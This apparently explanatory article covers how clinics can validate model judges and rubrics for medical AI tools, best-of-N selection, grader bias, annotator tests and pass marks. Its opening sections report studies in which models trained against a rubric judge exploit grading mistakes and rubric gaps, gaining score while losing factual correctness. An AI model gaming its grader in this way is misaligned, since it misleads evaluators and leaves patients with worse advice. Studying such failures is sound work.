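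Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore the lost points, so length wasn't the main cause. Training on the grouped rubric raised the physician-criteria score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so this isn't direct evidence of what clinicians would think. But in blind comparisons without a rubric, judges from two companies also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. One judge chose them in about 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

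Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished grading mistakes from gaps in the rubric as causes of such failures. They trained models with either a weak or a strong judge and checked the results with three leading models. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A typical mistake was to give credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

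A stronger judge didn't fix the rubric's gaps. The three leading models preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Models also did all of this judging and may share blind spots, but a general bias toward long answers can't explain why they preferred the original model's shorter answers when judging without the rubric.

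*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests that developers grade the same answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family, and treat a growing gap between the two scores as an early warning. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training starts. A clinic that buys its tool can't do either, but it can keep some of its own criteria secret from the vendor.

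### Choosing among several answers

Some tools write several drafts and send the one that a model judge scores highest. To validate the judge for this, the clinic might calculate the correlation between its scores and doctors' scores. The result can be badly misleading, as with these invented scores for four drafts of each reply:

| Message | Doctors' scores | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 88, 90, 92, 94 | 94, 92, 90, 88 |
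| Drug interaction | 48, 50, 52, 54 | 54, 52, 50, 48 |

Across all eight drafts, the correlation is 0.98, because the judge and the doctors both give much lower scores to the replies about the drug interaction. But the judge ranks the drafts for each message in exactly the wrong order, so it picks the worst draft for both messages.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer it scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would give. This method picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, not much better than the 25% expected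 from guessing.

The cause is the same as in the invented example. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Agreement among answers to the same prompt therefore contributed only

$$\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\times0.27\approx0.06$$

to the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest came from agreement about which prompts had better answers on average, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to one prompt.

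GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties became rare, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made them easy. In stricter tests with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

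Easy cases can make a judge look better than it is. Adding deliberately bad answers to the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. The clinic should therefore test its judge on drafts as similar to each other as those it will choose between, and report how much its choices improve draft quality.

Newer judges may do much better. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and achieved 69% of the possible improvement. All the results depend on reference scores that came with the dataset, not on scores from a new panel of people. Landesberg accepts that an overall correlation can be the right measure for comparing whole systems.

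### Model graders on two university exams

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human marks for 570 students on a computer-vision exam. Two people had independently marked each student out of 35, and their marks differed by 2.61 points on average. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the mean of the two human marks by an average of 1.64 points.

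This comparison flatters the model, because averaging two marks cancels some of the graders' errors. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, a model exactly as noisy as one human grader would be only about 2.26 points from the average. For a fairer test, the researchers treated the model as a third grader. For each student, with model mark $m$ and human marks $h_1$ and $h_2$, they calculated

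$$d=\frac{|m-h_1|+|m-h_2|}{2}-|h_1-h_2|$$

A negative average means the model disagrees with the people less than they disagree with each other. Gemini 3 Flash averaged −0.54 (95% interval −0.71 to −0.36). GPT-5.5's error of 2.43 would have beaten the 2.61, but on the fairer test the model was indistinguishable from a human grader.

Average error also doesn't show whether a grader marks too high or too low. A grader that is four points too high for half the students and four too low for the rest has the same average error as one that is always four too low, but their average signed errors, or biases, are 0 and −4. Gemini's cheaper Flash-Lite model had similar average errors under a lenient instruction and a strict one, but its biases were +4.01 and −5.44, so a student near the pass mark could pass under the lenient instruction and fail under the strict one.

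The strict instruction told models to be harsh and included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." It caused 14 of 17 open models to make average errors of at least 8 points out of 35. Three of them gave almost everyone zero. None of the models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did this badly on the exam.

On a machine-learning exam with 1,038 students, the same instruction made ten of the open models worse and seven better. The seven had been too generous, so the extra harshness cancelled part of their bias. An open model's accuracy on one exam also barely correlated with its accuracy on the other (rank correlation −0.07). These differences are more worrying because both exams came from one university. A clinic needs to validate its judge on its own drafts with the exact instructions it will use, and repeat the check whenever those instructions change.

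Training on human marks made the model graders more robust. After the researchers trained five small open models on about 3,900 graded answers from both exams, all five were at least as consistent with the human graders as those humans were with each other. Harsh instructions then raised the models' average error by at most 0.32 points.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding when a judge is good enough to replace people, which the third-grader comparison doesn't provide. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 outputs. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each output, whether the judge or that person comes closer to the others' ratings.

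Let $a$ be the share of outputs on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and $b$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge wins against that person if a statistical test supports

$$a > b-\varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is. After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people. For example, with 100 drafts and an allowance of 0.1, the results might be:

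| Doctor left out | Judge closer | Doctor closer | Tied | Does the judge win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 12 | 10 | 78 | Yes |
| Brown | 13 | 9 | 78 | Yes |
| Clark | 8 | 14 | 78 | No |

The judge wins against two of the three doctors, so it passes. Without the allowance, it wouldn't win against any of them, because the differences are too small to be statistically significant. The clinic should therefore set the allowance before it sees the results.

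Passing means the judge agrees with the panel about as well as a typical member does. The judge can still be wrong, since most of the panel may be wrong. It can also have a bias that distorts a tool's average, so the clinic still needs the correction based on a random sample of doctors' ratings.

In the original study, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets with some choice of prompt. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and got less encouraging results. It drops the requirement that the same people rate every output, which 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet. The test repeatedly replaces one human rating per output with the judge's and checks whether disagreement in the panel rises by more than a set limit, which is 10% by default.

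Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each judge used the best of five prompting techniques. Trying several prompts gives a judge more chances to pass by luck, so a clinic that does this should confirm the result on new drafts. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues recommend it only where people agree at least fairly well with each other, because otherwise the model has little shared judgement to match.

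### How experts set a pass mark

However detailed the scores are, the decision on a whole system is usually yes or no, so someone has to choose a pass mark. Professional exams have well-established methods for this. In the Angoff method, each expert imagines a candidate who is only just good enough and estimates how likely that candidate is to get each item right. For the ibuprofen rubric, one doctor might give these estimates for a barely acceptable tool:

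| Criterion | Points | Chance of meeting it | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 4 | 95% | 3.8 |
| Names a safer painkiller | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Lists the signs of bleeding | 2 | 70% | 1.4 |
| Gives a number to call | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

The total is 8.3. If four other doctors get 7.4, 8.6, 7.9 and 7.8, the average of the five totals is 8.0, which gives a pass mark of 80%. The doctors normally discuss their estimates and may revise them before the clinic takes the average.

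The method makes experts say what they would tolerate, and their answers can be alarming. This doctor would accept a tool that gets the ibuprofen advice wrong one time in 20. The clinic may decide that dangerous advice needs its own limit, whatever the total score. Keller and colleagues found that people's ideas of what is difficult are a poor guide to what is difficult for models, so it is also hard to imagine a barely acceptable AI system.

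The borderline-group method uses real performances instead. Doctors read batches of replies from several tools and judge each batch clearly acceptable, borderline or clearly unacceptable, without seeing the rubric scores. The pass mark is the median or average rubric score of the borderline batches. If the doctors judge seven batches borderline and these score 74, 76, 78, 79, 81, 83 and 86, the median is 79. Doctors don't have to guess how an imaginary tool would score, but the method needs enough tools of middling quality, and seven batches is a small sample.

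### A score close to the pass mark

Suppose a tool scores 82 with a standard error of 2, and the pass mark is 80. The score is one standard error above the mark. If the error is normally distributed and the clinic has no other information about the tool, there is about a 16% chance that its true score is below 80. To reduce that chance to 5%, the tool has to score

$$80+1.645\times2\approx83.3$$

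Other information can change this a lot. If similar tools have true scores that average 75 with a standard deviation of 4, the best estimate of this tool's true score falls to 80.6, and the chance that its true score is below 80 rises to about 37%.

The pass mark is uncertain too, because another panel would have chosen a somewhat different one. The five doctors' totals give the mark a standard error of about 2.1 points. Combining this with the tool's own standard error gives 2.9 points, so the chance that the tool is below the mark is about 24% and the required score is 84.7. If the same mark applies to every tool, it is reasonable to treat it as a decision that has no error once the panel has made it, but the clinic should still know how much the mark depends on which doctors it asked.

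A stricter requirement also rejects more good tools. A tool whose true score is 82 would reach 83.3 only about 26% of the time. A three-way rule avoids treating all these cases as failures:

| Score | Decision |
|---|---|
| 83.3 or more | Accept |
| Between 76.7 and 83.3 | Investigate |
| 76.7 or less | Reject |

At the lower limit, there is also a 5% chance that the tool's true score is above 80. If the score falls between the two limits, the clinic tests more messages or has doctors read the failures. With four times as many independent messages, the standard error halves and the range between them narrows to 78.4 to 81.6.

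The clinic shouldn't use further investigation to keep testing a tool until it passes. A tool whose true score is exactly 80 has a 5% chance of reaching 83.3 on any one test, but about a 14% chance of doing so at least once in three tests. The clinic should combine all the results instead of keeping the best one, and decide in advance how many rounds to run and what happens to a tool that is still in the middle after the last round.

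### How AI developers decide

Developers of the most capable models use thresholds to decide what safeguards a model needs. Here a high score is a warning, so the dangerous mistake is to conclude that a model is below the threshold when it isn't. If the threshold is 80 and a model scores 77 with a standard error of 2, there is about a 7% chance that it has crossed the threshold. A developer that requires 95% confidence therefore can't conclude that the model is below it.

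OpenAI used this kind of reasoning for its GPT-6 Astra model, in effect treating the middle verdict as a reason for caution before it had a final answer. In August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company classified Astra as its first model at that level on 1 September.

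Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), which reports the model's safety testing, combines tests with expert judgement on chemical and biological thresholds. Some judgement is hard to avoid because nobody can ethically let someone try to make a weapon with a model's help as a test. Experts have to decide how much they can infer about the real danger from a good result on safer tasks.

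But judgement also lets a developer find reasons to release a model it has already paid for. This is the best argument for a hard threshold. If a company has written down that a score of 80 requires stronger safeguards, it can't quietly exempt a model that scores 81, and outsiders can see whether it kept its word. A fixed rule is also quicker to apply when competitors are about to release their own models.

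The case against hard thresholds is that a precise number can rest on a poor measurement. Two models that score 79.9 and 80.1 are practically the same, but with a threshold of 80, only one would get the safeguards. Developers may also train towards the test, and the medical experiments show how far a score can then diverge from what it should measure. If experts find a danger that the test doesn't cover, a rule based only on the score would make the company ignore their finding.

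A developer can keep most of the benefit of a hard threshold by letting experts override it only to add safeguards. Experts could require stronger safeguards for a model that scores below the threshold, but couldn't waive them for one that scores above it. A bad test would sometimes hold back a harmless model, so the developer would also need a way to replace the test, and should do so before it knows how its next model scores.
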